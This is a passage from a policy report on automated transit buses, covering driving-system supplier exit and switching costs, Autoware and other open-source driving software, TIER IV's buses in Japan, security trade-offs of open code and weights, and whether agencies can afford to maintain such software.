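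Two more companies showed signs of trouble in September 2026. Sustainable Bus' *Bolloré plans Bluebus production shutdown and Blue Solutions Gen4 battery refocus* (2026) reports that the French group Bolloré is considering ending production of its Bluebus electric buses. Volkswagen was looking for an investor in MOIA, its automated ride service, and had reportedly lost the last two candidates, according to the German financial site FinanzNachrichten's *MOIA* (2026). MOIA had not closed, and Volkswagen still planned to start series production of its automated van in 2027, as Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026) reported. The outcome matters to JTA's operator, Beep, which planned to launch MOIA's vans in the United States.

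### A second driving system for Olli

The Contra Costa Transportation Authority, east of San Francisco, received a $7.5 million federal grant in 2019 for three pilots. One was to use Olli shuttles in Rossmoor, a gated community for people over 55 (Federal Transit Administration, 2021). Local Motors, the shuttle's maker, closed before the service could start, but Beep, which had agreed to resell Ollis, found a new automated driving system for them. By August 2023, Oxa's software was running on two of Beep's shuttles at a test site in Florida.

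Beep probably owned or leased the Rossmoor vehicles. Computer Weekly's *Oxa closes third US autonomous vehicle deployment* calls them Beep's shuttles, but that does not prove Beep legally owned them. If they were Beep's, Contra Costa did not have to arrange the refit itself, and Beep could hope to recover the cost from other customers.

The refit involved new driving software, which had to be adapted to how Olli's motors, brakes and steering respond. Beep connected Oxa's software to its own command centre. It is less clear whether the sensors changed. According to AutoVision News' *Beep & Local Motors Implement New Autonomous Shuttle Testing Initiative*, the original Olli had lidar, radar, satellite positioning and cameras. Oxa's system also uses lidar, radar and cameras, but it may need different sensor models or positions.

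The service did run, opening quietly on 22 July 2024, and Contra Costa Transportation Authority (2024) announced the official launch on 1 August. On weekdays, two shuttles took turns on a one-mile loop with two stops, according to Contra Costa Transportation Authority's *Automated Driving Systems* and local reports. Wood's *Autonomous shuttle launches* gives their speed as 12 mph and quotes a passenger who found some stops and starts "jerky" and the ride "fair-to-poor". An attendant on board could stop the shuttle.

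Rossmoor is good evidence that a second supplier can take over a vehicle, but weaker evidence for city streets, because the shuttles drove slowly through a gated community with an attendant aboard. Contra Costa also planned to run the new service for only about eight months, until mid-March 2025, and Oxa's departure from passenger transport became public later that year.

Volkswagen has also had to change driving systems. It was developing an automated version of its ID. Buzz electric van with the American company Argo AI, which closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. Volkswagen then turned to Mobileye. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reported that MOIA's passengers in Hamburg were still riding with safety operators in July 2026. The change took years even for a manufacturer with full knowledge of the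 van's brakes, steering and wiring, although Volkswagen was also turning a prototype into a product.

Agencies may eventually have a choice of ADS supplier for the ID. Buzz. *May Mobility lässt 10.000 ID. Buzz zu Robotaxis umbauen* (2026) reports that May Mobility plans to put more than 10,000 automated ID. Buzz vans on the road by the end of 2031. If both projects succeed, two ADS suppliers will have experience with the same van. An agency whose supplier left would then have an obvious candidate to replace it, although its vans might still need new sensors and computers.

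### What the new supplier has to connect

If an agency owns its buses and its ADS supplier leaves, a new supplier needs the bus manufacturer's message formats and limits, and must measure how the steering and brakes respond. If the brakes act 0.3 seconds later than the software is set up for, a bus at 30 km/h travels 2.5 metres further before it starts to slow. The delay may differ between an empty bus and a full one, so the supplier needs several weeks with a real vehicle. The manufacturer may also refuse to honour the warranty if it has not approved the new software's connection to the bus.

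The sensors are harder to reuse than they look. A neural network that learned from cameras at roof height may perform worse with cameras behind the windscreen. The software must also know exactly which way each sensor points. An angular error θ moves an object at distance d sideways by

e = d · tan(θ).

With an error of one degree, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears 0.7 metres from their true position, which may be the difference between being on the kerb and in the road. Most suppliers will probably prefer to fit their own sensors and computer, which costs more than keeping the old equipment but avoids retraining the networks to work with it.

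A map contains lanes and crossings that any supplier can use. It may also contain landmarks in a form that only one localisation program can read, so the new supplier would have to survey the route again. On a 3.5-mile loop, this is a small job. Connecting the control centre can take longer, because different systems require different actions from remote staff. With one ADS, the operator may have to approve overtaking a parked van, while with another the operator has to draw a path around it. The agency then has to change its screens and procedures and retrain its staff.

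A new supplier has to start safety validation almost from the beginning. It can use the old hazard list, test scenarios and route recordings, but not the old results. NAVI's 61,000 miles with Oxa's software are very weak evidence of how often another company's ADS would cause an incident on Bay Street. In Europe, a new ADS would also need a new approval.

Existing standards cover some of these connections:

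| Connection | Relevant standard | What it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and engine or motor | SAE J1939, a set of messages between control units in heavy vehicles | Whether the bus accepts commands from an outside computer, and how fast it responds |
| Steering | No common standard for commands from another company's ADS | Message format, steering limits, and what happens if the signal fails |
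| Sensor data | ISO 23150, for data passing from sensors to the software that combines them | Sensor positions, and the images on which the networks learned |
| Maps | ASAM OpenDRIVE, a format for roads and lanes | Landmarks for a particular localisation program |
| Test scenarios | ASAM OpenSCENARIO, a format for describing traffic situations | Which scenarios matter on the route, and what counts as a pass |
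| Timetables and vehicle positions | GTFS, or NeTEx and SIRI in Europe | Remote permission to overtake or leave a planned path |
| Safety | UL 4600 for safety cases; ISO 22737 for low-speed automated vehicles on fixed routes | Evidence for this ADS on this bus and route |

The standards are most useful for timetables and vehicle positions, because agencies have long bought the systems that handle this data from different companies. They are weakest for steering and remote supervision. An agency that wants to be able to change suppliers could therefore require the bus manufacturer to document the control interface and support it for the life of the bus. The manufacturer might reasonably insist on approving each new ADS, since a wrong steering command can injure people.

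### How New York and Paris made train control interchangeable

Metro operators have faced a similar problem. In communications-based train control, a computer on board determines the train's position and radios it to equipment beside the track, which sends back the point up to which the train may safely run. If every supplier uses its own messages, a train with one company's computer cannot use a line with another company's equipment. The company that wins the first contract can then expect to win most of the later ones.

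In 1999, New York chose a lead supplier, now part of Siemens, for its Canarsie subway line. It planned for other companies to use that supplier's interface specifications to build compatible equipment. The city's transit authority later paid about $100 million for a test installation on the Culver line in Brooklyn. By the end of 2015, Siemens and Thales had shown there that their equipment could work together. That year, the authority bought equipment for the Queens Boulevard line from both companies and gave Mitsubishi a contract of about $1.2 million to demonstrate that its equipment was compatible too.

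New York thus needed about 16 years to get two interchangeable suppliers, but adding a candidate was then comparatively cheap. It is hard to tell how much the competition saved, because the price of signalling work in New York also depends heavily on labour and on how often crews can access the track. Another benefit is that the arrangement does not depend on one company's future. Thales has since sold its signalling business to Hitachi, and New York can still buy from Siemens.

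In Paris, RATP divided its OCTYS system into trackside, onboard and radio equipment with fixed interfaces between them. Line 3 began using it in 2010, and line 5 followed a few years later with trackside equipment from Siemens and onboard equipment from another company. The cost of making the equipment interchangeable is harder to isolate than in New York because RATP paid for it while renewing whole lines. Mixing suppliers also made it more complicated to demonstrate that the system was safe.

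Buses need a simpler kind of interchangeability than trains. An ADS controls one vehicle and does not have to exchange safety messages with a competitor's equipment every few hundred metres. A standard for steering and braking commands could cover most of that control. But it would not make one company's pedestrian detector work with another's cameras, whereas the messages between a train and the track can be specified completely.

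The scale is also different. A $100 million test programme would cost $5 million per bus for a fleet of 20, but $5,000 per bus if it served 20,000. No single bus agency could justify it. The federal government or a large group of buyers might, but they would risk standardising an interface before manufacturers know what makes a good one.

### What lock-in is worth to the supplier

An agency can also be locked in to a supplier that stays. Suppose it would cost S to move N buses to another ADS, and the buses have T years of use left. The most the existing supplier can add to a competitor's annual price per bus before switching pays is

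x = S / (N · T).

As an illustration, if switching 20 buses costs $6 million and five years of use remain, the result is

$6,000,000 / (20 × 5) = $60,000 per bus per year.

At any smaller premium, the agency saves money by staying. If it earns or pays 5 percent interest, the limit rises to about $69,000, because the agency pays the switching cost immediately and the savings come later.

The annual limit rises as the buses age. It would be $30,000 with ten years left and $150,000 with two. Apart from interest, the supplier's total gain cannot exceed the $6 million switching cost in either case, but an agency that negotiates a renewal late in a bus's life faces a much higher annual price.

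Small fleets are worse off because much of the work does not depend on the number of buses. Suppose that mapping, integration and the new safety case cost $4 million for any fleet, and that refitting each bus costs $100,000. With five years of use left, the limits are:

| Fleet | Cost of switching | Highest premium per bus per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 buses | $4.4 million | $220,000 |
| 20 buses | $6 million | $60,000 |
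| 200 buses | $24 million | $24,000 |

An agency with four buses is unlikely to pay $220,000 extra for each, because it can switch off the automation and use human drivers for less. If automated driving saves $40,000 per bus per year compared with human drivers, the agency will refuse a premium above that amount, however much changing the ADS would cost. Keeping a steering wheel therefore helps the agency in price negotiations, even if the wheel has not been used for years.

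These are upper limits, and a supplier may charge less to protect its reputation or win the agency's next order. An agency can also fix renewal prices in the original contract. If it secures reusable maps and a documented control interface that cut the switching cost from $6 million to $3 million, the limit for 20 buses falls from $60,000 to $30,000. If the supplier leaves, none of this protects the agency, which must pay the full switching cost, hire drivers or park the buses.

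### A 12-year bus and its software

A federally funded heavy bus has a minimum life of 12 years, which is a long time for an ADS supplier. A Navya shuttle from 2015, the company's first year of service, would have been eight years old when the company went into liquidation. If Oxa's support for American transit shuttles ends at the close of 2026, it will have lasted little more than three years.

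Suppose there is a constant chance q that an ADS supplier stops supporting its product in any given year. The chance that support lasts n years is

P = (1 − q)^n.

If q is 10 percent, support has a 59 percent chance of lasting five years but only a 28 percent chance of lasting twelve. Even if q is 5 percent, twelve years of support is only slightly more likely than not. The industry is too young for anyone to have a reliable figure for q, but an agency that buys a heavy bus should plan to replace the bus's ADS at least once. The computers and sensors may also become obsolete before the body does.

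Because of this mismatch, JTA proposes treating the driving technology separately from the vehicle. It argues that most of an automated vehicle's value is in software, sensors and other technology that keeps changing, and it wants FTA to write useful-life guidance that reflects this.

Losing the ADS supplier could cost an agency much more if nobody can drive the bus manually. Suppose such a bus costs $900,000, the federal government pays 80 percent, and the supplier leaves after five years. If the agency finds no replacement and has to retire the bus, seven-twelfths of the price, or $525,000, is still undepreciated. FTA can generally reclaim its share of the remaining value, which would be $420,000 per bus. A bus with a steering wheel could stay in service with a driver, and the agency would owe nothing.

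If FTA gave the ADS its own useful life of, say, four years, agencies could plan for its replacement and request the money without justifying a new bus. The federal government might then pay for three driving systems over the life of one bus. Suppliers might also treat four years as the normal support period and charge extra for anything longer. The proposal would still make grants more realistic, provided that FTA paid only for buses that can accept a different ADS. If a sealed shuttle works only with one company's software, a separate useful life would change the accounts, but the agency would still have a vehicle it could not use.

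## Is there open driving software that an agency could run and change?

If an agency's buses used open-source driving software, the agency could keep running and changing it after the supplier left. Complete open-source systems already exist and are free to download. Autoware is the most relevant to transit. Several universities use it in test vehicles, and the Japanese company TIER IV uses it in the buses it sells. But no transit agency appears to maintain an Autoware bus itself, and the public code is only part of what such a bus needs.

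### What Autoware contains

Shinpei Kato first developed Autoware at Nagoya University. The project started in 2015, and industry soon wanted more support than an academic group could give, according to *Real-Life Experiences in Using Open Source for Autonomy Applications* (Malayjerdi, Sell and colleagues, 2024). TIER IV took over maintenance in December 2015 and handed the project to the non-profit Autoware Foundation in 2018. The foundation released version 2.0 on 2 November 2026.

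Autoware Foundation's *Architecture 2.0* lists seven components: sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and vehicle. To find the bus's position, Autoware compares each lidar scan with a stored three-dimensional map. Its method, the normal distributions transform, divides the map into small cells and records the average position μ and the spread C of the points in each cell. The program tries slightly different positions for the bus and looks for the highest score:

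score = Σ exp(−½ (xᵢ − μᵢ)ᵀ Cᵢ⁻¹ (xᵢ − μᵢ)),

where xᵢ is a lidar point as it would appear on the map from the assumed position. A point that lands on a mapped surface adds almost 1 to the score, and a point that lands far from one adds almost nothing. Beside a row of buildings, even a small position error lowers the score sharply. On an open square, many positions score about equally well, and the bus may lose track of where it is.

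The standard configuration uses lidar alone to detect objects and cameras to read traffic lights. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Launch Autoware*, an integrator (whoever fits the software to a particular vehicle) can choose another configuration that adds cameras and radar for object detection.

Version 2.0 offers two planners. The default follows written rules. The other, the Diffusion Planner, is a neural network that starts from random paths and refines them in steps until they resemble the driving in its training data. The new design allows several planners to propose paths at once, and a "selector" removes the unsafe ones and picks the best of the rest. However, version 2.0.0 does not start the selector yet, so it runs one planner at a time and puts the path through a simpler check before the bus follows it. An agency that chose the learned planner today would therefore run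 it without the new design's main safeguard.

#### Core and Universe

The code comes in two main collections, Autoware Core and Autoware Universe. The Autoware Foundation maintains Core, and its *What belongs in Autoware Core* requires each package to pass automated tests, have named maintainers, and use message formats that do not belong to one company. In Universe, the original contributors maintain their own packages and choose their own quality standards, according to the foundation's *Autoware concepts*.

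A normal installation runs programs from both collections, so an agency cannot assume that all the software on its bus meets the standards for Core. It would have to find out who maintains each package and what tests exist for it.

#### The licence and the people in charge

Autoware's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and sets few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices. It does not require anyone to publish their changes, so a supplier can build a closed product on Autoware. A city that buys that product may get no more source code than it would from any other supplier.

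The licence lets an agency use the contributors' patents, but it cannot protect the agency from patents held by others. TIER IV has joined a group of companies that promise not to use certain patents against each other's open-source software, which reduces the risk somewhat (AutoTechInsight's *TIER IV joins OIN 2.0 patent non-aggression framework for open-source technologies*).

Member organisations govern the project through the foundation. Under the Autoware Foundation's *Charter* (2018), last updated in November 2026, only members in the two highest categories, Strategic and Premium, have a vote on the committee that steers the technical work. Strategic members can also seek a voting seat on the board. A transit agency that joined in a lower category could attend meetings and propose projects but not vote. The charter also lets the board set up advisory councils of end users, where agencies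 could press for features such as better docking.

An agency that disagrees with the foundation can copy the code and develop it separately, which a proprietary supplier would not normally allow. The agency would then have to merge the foundation's later fixes into its own version or do without them.

#### What the integrator has to add

The Autoware Foundation publishes step-by-step instructions for putting the software on a vehicle. They show how much work remains after the download:

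| Part | What Autoware provides | What the integrator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle interface | Message formats and an example | A drive-by-wire vehicle, and a program that translates commands for its brakes and steering |
| Sensors | Software for processing sensor data and a sample configuration | The sensors, and exact measurements of where each one sits and points |
| Maps | File formats and a sample map | A lidar map of the route and a second map with lanes, crossings and traffic rules |
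| Settings | Default values, including a top speed of 15 km/h | Values that suit the bus and the street |
| Safety | Software tests and simulation tools | A safety case, with evidence for this bus on this route |

The vehicle interface is the hardest part for an agency to supply because it depends on the bus manufacturer's cooperation, even if the rest of the software is open.

### How Apollo differs

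Apollo also has an Apache 2.0 licence, but the Chinese technology company Baidu develops it and decides its direction. Malayjerdi and colleagues find that Apollo contains more proprietary elements than Autoware and is harder to adapt to different vehicles. An agency could copy Apollo's code too, but Apollo has no equivalent of the Autoware Foundation where the agency could argue for a change.

The two systems also pass data between their programs differently. Autoware generally sends the data in packets, while Apollo puts it in memory that several programs can read. In a test by Jung and colleagues, large sensor messages took about 38 milliseconds with Autoware's method and less than 0.002 milliseconds with Apollo's. A bus at 30 km/h travels about 30 centimetres in 38 milliseconds. Autoware's longer delay is a disadvantage but not a decisive one. As the Autoware Foundation's *Architecture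 design* argues, a predictable delay matters more than a short one, because engineers can allow for it when they set braking distances.

The US rules on Chinese driving software give American agencies another reason for caution. They exempt programs whose complete source code is public, but not versions that a company has modified for its own products and kept private.

### What two universities learned

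#### A shuttle in Tallinn

Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia began building its own shuttle, iseAuto, in 2017. By using Autoware, the team had a working vehicle within a year. In 2022, TalTech started a second version for campuses and business parks, with a speed of about 20 km/h. Autoware runs on the main computer, and a program written at TalTech passes its commands to separate controllers for the vehicle's functions. If something fails, additional safety controllers that do not depend on Autoware bring the shuttle to a controlled stop.

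TalTech has run pilots in several European projects, including a public service in a Tallinn business park. Its summary gives no figures for breakdowns or human takeovers, so it is better evidence that a university can build such a shuttle than that the shuttle is reliable enough for daily service. TalTech calls the project open, but partner laboratories get full access under collaboration agreements.

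The team complained most about constant change. Autoware went through three generations in a few years, each with a different structure, and the team expected the move to the latest one to take at least six months. The simulator caused even more trouble because its sponsor, the electronics company LG, ended the project in 2022. The university needed almost a year to move its virtual test area, vehicle model and scenarios to another simulator. Open-source software therefore does not remove the risk that a supplier leaves. TalTech could have kept using the old simulator, but it would have had to maintain it itself.

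Malayjerdi and colleagues recommend that open-source projects define stable interfaces and say how long they will keep them, so that users can update one part of the software without rewriting everything connected to it. They also report that new team members found it increasingly difficult to learn the code.

#### A car in Buffalo

A team at the University at Buffalo in New York State had similar problems when it moved a 2017 Lincoln sedan to a newer release of Autoware. Meka, Gutha and colleagues report in *Driving On* that the car's graphics card could not run the software libraries behind the new release's neural networks, so the team had to upgrade the computer.

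They also had to change the vehicle interface. The newer Autoware sends an emergency message that triggers the car to enter a safe state. If the interface is not set up to receive this message, Autoware sends no commands to move or brake. This is a sensible precaution, but an engineer who missed this requirement would have a car that would not drive for no obvious reason.

Mapping was also difficult. The team's map covered about 108,000 square metres, but the team wanted one almost four times as large. Several free mapping programs drifted or failed on larger areas. The team also had to align the map with the real world by hand, converting it back and forth between file formats. On the road, localisation usually worked well but was less reliable among moving objects and in places with few features, as expected from the scoring method.

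The results for braking are less clear. The team calibrated how far the car should press the brake pedal and reports that this halved the error in braking force compared with manual driving. But the average braking force after calibration was 96 newton metres, against 199 for the human driver and 187 with the default settings. On that measure, calibration made the car less like the human driver. The test runs may have involved different amounts of braking. Before accepting such a change, an agency should test the default and calibrated versions on the same stops.

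The Buffalo team moved to version 0.45.1. Version 2.0 has since rearranged the sample vehicle and sensor files that integrators copy, so the next upgrade will probably require some of the same work.

### TIER IV's buses in Japan

Autoware has gone furthest in public transport in Japan, where TIER IV sells an electric bus called the Minibus. In October 2024 the regional transport bureau approved one for driverless operation in Shiojiri, a city of about 65,000 people. The route runs 1.2 kilometres between the station and city hall, with a top speed of 35 km/h (北陸信越運輸局, *自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について*, 2024). A second permit, under the Road Traffic Act, had been granted by January 2025 (The Manila Times, 2025).

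The driverless trial that winter covered a shorter distance than the approved route. In *自動運転をトリガーとした地域交通DX*, city official 太田 (2026) reports that the bus covered 460 metres on the way to city hall with nobody in the driver's seat and returned with a driver. The city describes this as a first for Japan on an ordinary road shared with pedestrians. In May 2025 the city began regular runs on a longer route with a driver on board, on alternate Fridays and Saturdays, according to The Safety Japan's *長野県塩尻市が自動運転の社会実装を目指し、レベル4による自動運転バスを運行* (2025). Regular driverless service on two routes is a goal for 2027.

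The approvals show that a regulator will accept a bus with Autoware-based software for a particular route. But 460 metres is too short a distance to show much about how often the software fails.

In Komatsu, a Minibus carries paying passengers on a 4.4-kilometre route between the railway station and the airport. It has eight lidars, six radars and 19 cameras. In March 2026 the city's newsletter reported that the bus still had a driver, who does all the driving whenever passengers are standing (広報こまつ, 2026). The city had planned to have driverless approval for the whole route by fiscal 2025 (小松市, 2024), so removing the driver is taking longer than it expected, even with a leading supplier and a simple route.

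#### How much of the bus is open

TIER IV sells Pilot.Auto, its own product built on Autoware, rather than just installing the public version. With it, the company sells Web.Auto, a development and fleet management service. When it launched them, TIER IV (2022) said customers could build their systems to its "proprietary reference design specifications". The company also offers map making, tuning, repairs and over-the-air updates (TIER IV).

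Other companies supply parts of the bus service in Komatsu. Aisan Technology made the maps, and BOLDLY provides remote monitoring and fleet management, according to EVMagz. A city that downloaded Autoware would not get these maps or services with it.

TIER IV has published a great deal of its driving code through Autoware, but outsiders cannot tell what share of the software on a Minibus is public. A city could find out by requiring a list of every program on the bus, with its version, licence and any changes TIER IV has made. The list would cost the company little and show the city which parts another firm could take over.

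The share may also fall over time. In the new Autoware design, members of the foundation can plug their own proprietary neural networks into the planning system. A supplier could then truthfully advertise an Autoware bus even if a proprietary network planned its path.

### Does any public agency maintain one itself?

Shiojiri comes closest. According to Mitsubishi Electric's *【長野県塩尻市】地域公共交通確保維持改善事業費補助金（自動運転社会実装推進事業）の採択について*, the city's promotion corporation, a public body, bought its Minibus in fiscal 2023. The corporation also runs the service, but TIER IV supplies the ADS and applied for the driverless approval. The city wants local people to run the driverless service, which is a different job from maintaining the software.

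Fukui, another Japanese city, planned a similar division of work for its autumn 2026 trial, with a local bus company running the vehicle and TIER IV supplying both the bus and the ADS (福井市's *ふくい自動運転導入プロジェクト*). In Australia, TIER IV has delivered a 15-seat bus to the transport research organisation NTRO, which plans to offer trials to state authorities and bus operators, according to 日本時事新聞's *ティアフォー、豪州に自動運転バス 15人乗りの電気バスで試験、公道での実証目指す* (2026).

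Munich is trying an arrangement that may suit large agencies better. TIER IV (2026) describes a three-year, €20 million project in which the Technical University of Munich is adapting Autoware to a full-size city bus. The manufacturer MAN provides the electronic controls for the brakes and steering, and the bus will run on routes of MVG, the city's transport company, with safety staff on board. The public university will know the software in detail, and MAN is helping to connect it to the bus's controls, which is the hardest connection for outsiders to build. MVG will still depend on the university's engineers, who may move on when the grant ends.

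Some agency may be maintaining Autoware without publicity, but others have no well-known example to copy. Even if the licence allows an agency to maintain the software, the agency may not be able to afford the engineers.

### Changing how close the bus stops to the kerb

Suppose an agency runs an Autoware bus that stops 25 centimetres from the kerb. Passengers with wheelchairs or pushchairs find the gap too wide, so the agency wants to reduce it to 15 centimetres.

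With the rule-based planner, an engineer may need to change only one number. Autoware's program for pulling over has a setting called margin_from_boundary, the distance the bus should keep from the edge of the lane. The engineer changes it in the agency's own copy of the planning settings, and the new value replaces the default when the software starts. If the dispatch system sends the bus an exact stopping position, the engineer has to move that position instead.

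The number alone does not determine the real gap. The lane edge on the map may be slightly off, the bus may misjudge its own position, and the steering may not follow the planned path perfectly. If these errors are independent, their combined standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is

σ = √(σ_map² + σ_position² + σ_steering²).

With errors of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres, the combined σ is about 7 centimetres. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, a bus that aims for a gap of 25 centimetres touches the kerb about once in 5,000 stops, and one that aims for 15 centimetres touches it about once in 60. For a bus that makes 60 stops a day, that is the difference between touching the kerb every few months and about once a day. Calibrating the steering better, so that its error falls from 5 to 3 centimetres, would cut the rate at 15 centimetres only to about once in 200 stops, so the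 agency might settle for a gap of 18 or 20 centimetres.

The bus's angle to the kerb also matters. The Shiojiri bus is 7.19 metres long, so if it stops one degree out of line, one end is about 13 centimetres further from the kerb than the other.

The engineer next tries the setting in Autoware's planning simulator, with a car parked at the stop, a cyclist passing and passengers waiting near the edge. This shows whether the software still finds a path and whether the front corner of the bus would sweep over the pavement. The engineer can learn little about real position errors from this test, because the simulator normally gives the planner a perfect position. Replaying recordings from the route can show how much the measured position varies at each stop.

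Next, the agency can test the new setting on a closed track, with a soft barrier in place of the kerb. Measuring the gap at both ends of the bus at every stop is more efficient than counting collisions. After 300 stops without a touch, the agency could say only that the collision rate is probably below one in 100. A hundred measurements would give the spread of the gaps to within about 7 percent, enough to usefully estimate how often the bus would touch the kerb. The tests should include an empty bus, a full bus and wet roads. After that, the agency can try the new setting in service with an attendant.

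The agency does not need to repeat every test it ever ran. The change does not affect how the software reads traffic lights. But the agency has to validate again:

- the path into and out of each stop, including the sweep of the corners
- how the bus reacts to people standing near the kerb, since it may now brake for them or pass too close
- emergency stops while it is pulling in
- the doors and wheelchair ramp at the new distance
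- the map at every stop, because an error of 10 centimetres that used to be harmless no longer is.

It also has to revise the safety case and, where the law requires it, get the change approved.

The same task would be harder with the learned planner, the Diffusion Planner. It does not take its path from the rule-based pull-over program, so changing that program's setting would probably have no effect. The engineer would have to correct the path after the network produced it, or retrain the network with examples of closer stops and then test much more of its driving.

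### What the open neural networks include

Since 2025, several organisations have released neural networks that plan a vehicle's path or drive from raw sensor data. "Open" can mean they have published the weights, the training code, the training data, or some combination of these.

The Diffusion Planner is among the most open options. Its weights and the version of the training code used to produce them are public under the Apache 2.0 licence. Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Diffusion Planner* reports that version 1.0, from September 2025, added 4 million synthetic and 1.5 million real data points, but the recordings themselves are not published. An agency could therefore retrain the network with its own data but could not check whether the original data included, for example, enough wheelchair users at night.

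The download page, *Diffusion Planner*, keeps each release under a fixed version number and includes instructions to choose one explicitly. If an agency does so, an overnight update won't replace the neural network on its buses, which is an advantage over relying on a supplier that controls the update server.

Another package in Autoware Universe uses a single network to turn six camera images into a path. Its developers trained it on simulator data, so it would need much more work before it could drive a bus. On 11 November 2026, the Autoware Foundation released AutoE2E, which it says will scale from advanced driver assistance to Level 4 (Autoware Foundation's *News*), and TIER IV (2026) announced an open-source system that it says adapts to different maps and sensors. If TIER IV's system does adapt this way, it could make changing vehicles or suppliers cheaper. Awan reported earlier that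 TIER IV planned to try a learned system at 50 locations in Japan from early 2026. That trial should eventually provide better evidence than the announcements.

The chip company NVIDIA has released its Alpamayo 2 Super model under a licence that permits commercial use (AutoTechInsight's *Nvidia releases Alpamayo 2 Super open model for commercial autonomous vehicle development*). TIER IV plans to integrate NVIDIA's Alpamayo tools, which include models, simulation software and datasets, into Autoware (AutoTechInsight's *Tier IV accelerates autonomous driving collaboration with Nvidia using Alpamayo and Cosmos* (2026)). The model may have been trained on data beyond the published datasets.

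The licences of the Diffusion Planner and Alpamayo 2 Super would let an agency use the models on a paid bus service, but that does not mean the models are fit for one. Apache 2.0 provides the software without warranty, so an agency would have little chance of recovering damages from the developers after a crash. The EU's new product liability rules exempt free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a bus and sells the bus can still be liable.

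### Does openness make a bus safer or easier to attack?

Supporters argue that more people can find faults in public code. Autoware Foundation's *Open source philosophy* lists inspection and validation by outside experts among the benefits. Researchers have used this access to study bugs in both Autoware and Apollo, in work cited by Jung and colleagues. That study would have been much harder to do with proprietary systems.

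But the benefit depends on someone examining the right code. Many people may read Autoware's planner, while perhaps only three engineers see the program that connects it to one city's buses. A supplier with a closed system and 50 full-time testers could easily find more faults than volunteers. An agency gains most from open software when it pays an expert to examine it, because the expert needs no permission from a supplier and can publish the findings for other agencies to check.

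Critics reply that attackers can read the code too, although many attacks do not require reading it. TalTech has tested one such attack on its shuttle, using false lidar and position signals.

Public weights help attackers more than public code does. Someone who has a camera network's weights can calculate which small changes to an image are most likely to mislead it. A common method is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

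where x is the original image, L measures the network's error, ∇L(x) shows how changing each pixel would affect that error, and ε keeps the changes small. An attacker could use this to design a sticker that makes a red light harder to recognise. Without the weights, the attacker would have to train a similar network and hope that the same sticker fooled both. Such attacks are less reliable on a street than on a computer, because distance, angle and light keep changing. An agency can reduce the danger further by comparing the camera's result with a signal sent directly by the traffic light.

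When an open-source project publishes a security fix, it also shows attackers where the weakness was, so any bus without the fix becomes an easier target. An agency that has modified the software needs time to merge and test the fix, so its buses can stay exposed for longer. A proprietary supplier can prepare a fix privately and install it on every bus at once, but if it chooses not to fix a fault, its customers may never learn about it.

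An agency that uses public driving code should still keep its signing keys, passwords and remote access details secret, and it need not publish the layout of its control centre's network. For most of the driving code, being able to hire any competent reviewer is probably more useful to an agency than secrecy. Secrecy is easier to justify for the weights of the neural networks that process camera images, but if an agency uses a public neural network, those weights are already public.

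## Do agencies have the people and money to maintain driving software, alone or together?

Most transit agencies could not maintain an automated driving system alone, even if they had the source code, the model weights and a licence to change them. They lack the engineers, and few run enough automated buses to justify hiring them. A group of agencies could share the cost, as some already do with simpler software.

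### The capacity objection

Oxa, whose software drives Jacksonville's vans, gives an idea of what it takes to develop ADS. City AM's *Autonomous vehicle firm Oxa taps BP, Nvidia in $103m funding round* reports that Oxa has about 400 staff and, in its latest accounts, lost £68.9 million on turnover of £3.1 million. This implies costs of roughly £72 million ($96 million) a year, more than two and a half times what JTA agreed to pay Beep for five years of the entire NAVI service.

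An agency maintaining only one finished system on one route would need far fewer people. Part of Oxa's loss also comes from a share incentive plan. But even RATP's laboratory in Paris, which checks suppliers' software, has about 25 people.

If an agency could manage with ten engineers at $200,000 each, the team would cost $2 million a year. Those ten would have to cover perception, planning, vehicle controls, security, testing and the safety case, and take turns on call. If automation saved $40,000 per bus per year over human drivers, the agency would need 50 automated buses just to pay for its engineers. For a fleet of 14, like Jacksonville's, the team would cost about $143,000 per vehicle a year.

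Gabriel Lopez-Bernal, who heads a company that sells onboard internet connections to transit operators, writes in Mass Transit's *Best Practices* (2026) that tenders demand source code for security reasons, although agencies rarely have the capacity to audit complex AI systems. He adds that leading suppliers have security teams that serve hundreds of customers. He has a commercial interest in the argument, but he is probably right about staffing. He also points out that federal grants fund capital purchases, while subscription software is a continuing expense. An agency's own engineers would be a continuing expense too, so a grant might pay for the buses but not the engineers' salaries.

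Bill Brown of SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit agency, described the same problem with hardware in *Passenger rail vehicle depot-level electronic maintenance* (2008). Buyers of long-lived equipment often specify the tools they will need to maintain it, but Brown called this an "unrealistic hope" if the organisation is not set up for the work. Suppliers also charge for rights to source code, so an agency that will never use it may do better to ask for a lower price or longer support.

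### The software that agencies already share

Agencies have maintained open-source software together for more than 15 years, mostly for passenger information. TriMet, the agency for Portland, Oregon, started OpenTripPlanner in 2009 to plan journeys that combine public transport with walking and cycling. OneBusAway, which shows when the next bus will arrive, began as a student project at the University of Washington in 2008. A white paper by University of South Florida researchers, attached to the Federal Transit Administration's *Mobility on Demand (MOD) Sandbox Demonstration* (2021), lists OneBusAway users in New York, San Diego and Washington, and national versions of OpenTripPlanner in Norway and Finland.

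Agencies have a formal say in both projects. OneBusAway's board has three seats each for agencies, universities, companies or non-profits, and individual developers. Every change to OpenTripPlanner needs approval from at least two committee members from different organisations. The Linux Foundation counts 1,032 contributors to OpenTripPlanner and puts the software's value at $14 million, about a seventh of Oxa's costs for one year.

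Some agencies have saved money by using open-source software. *How open-source platforms helped 2 agencies manage real-time info* (Anderson, 2017) reports that Sound Transit, in the Seattle area, had paid more than $25,000 a year for a proprietary trip planner before it switched to OpenTripPlanner in 2013, and that Denver's agency expected to save $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Anderson works for a consultancy that helps to run OpenTripPlanner. Sound Transit also saves less than the old fee, because it pays a vendor to support and improve the program.

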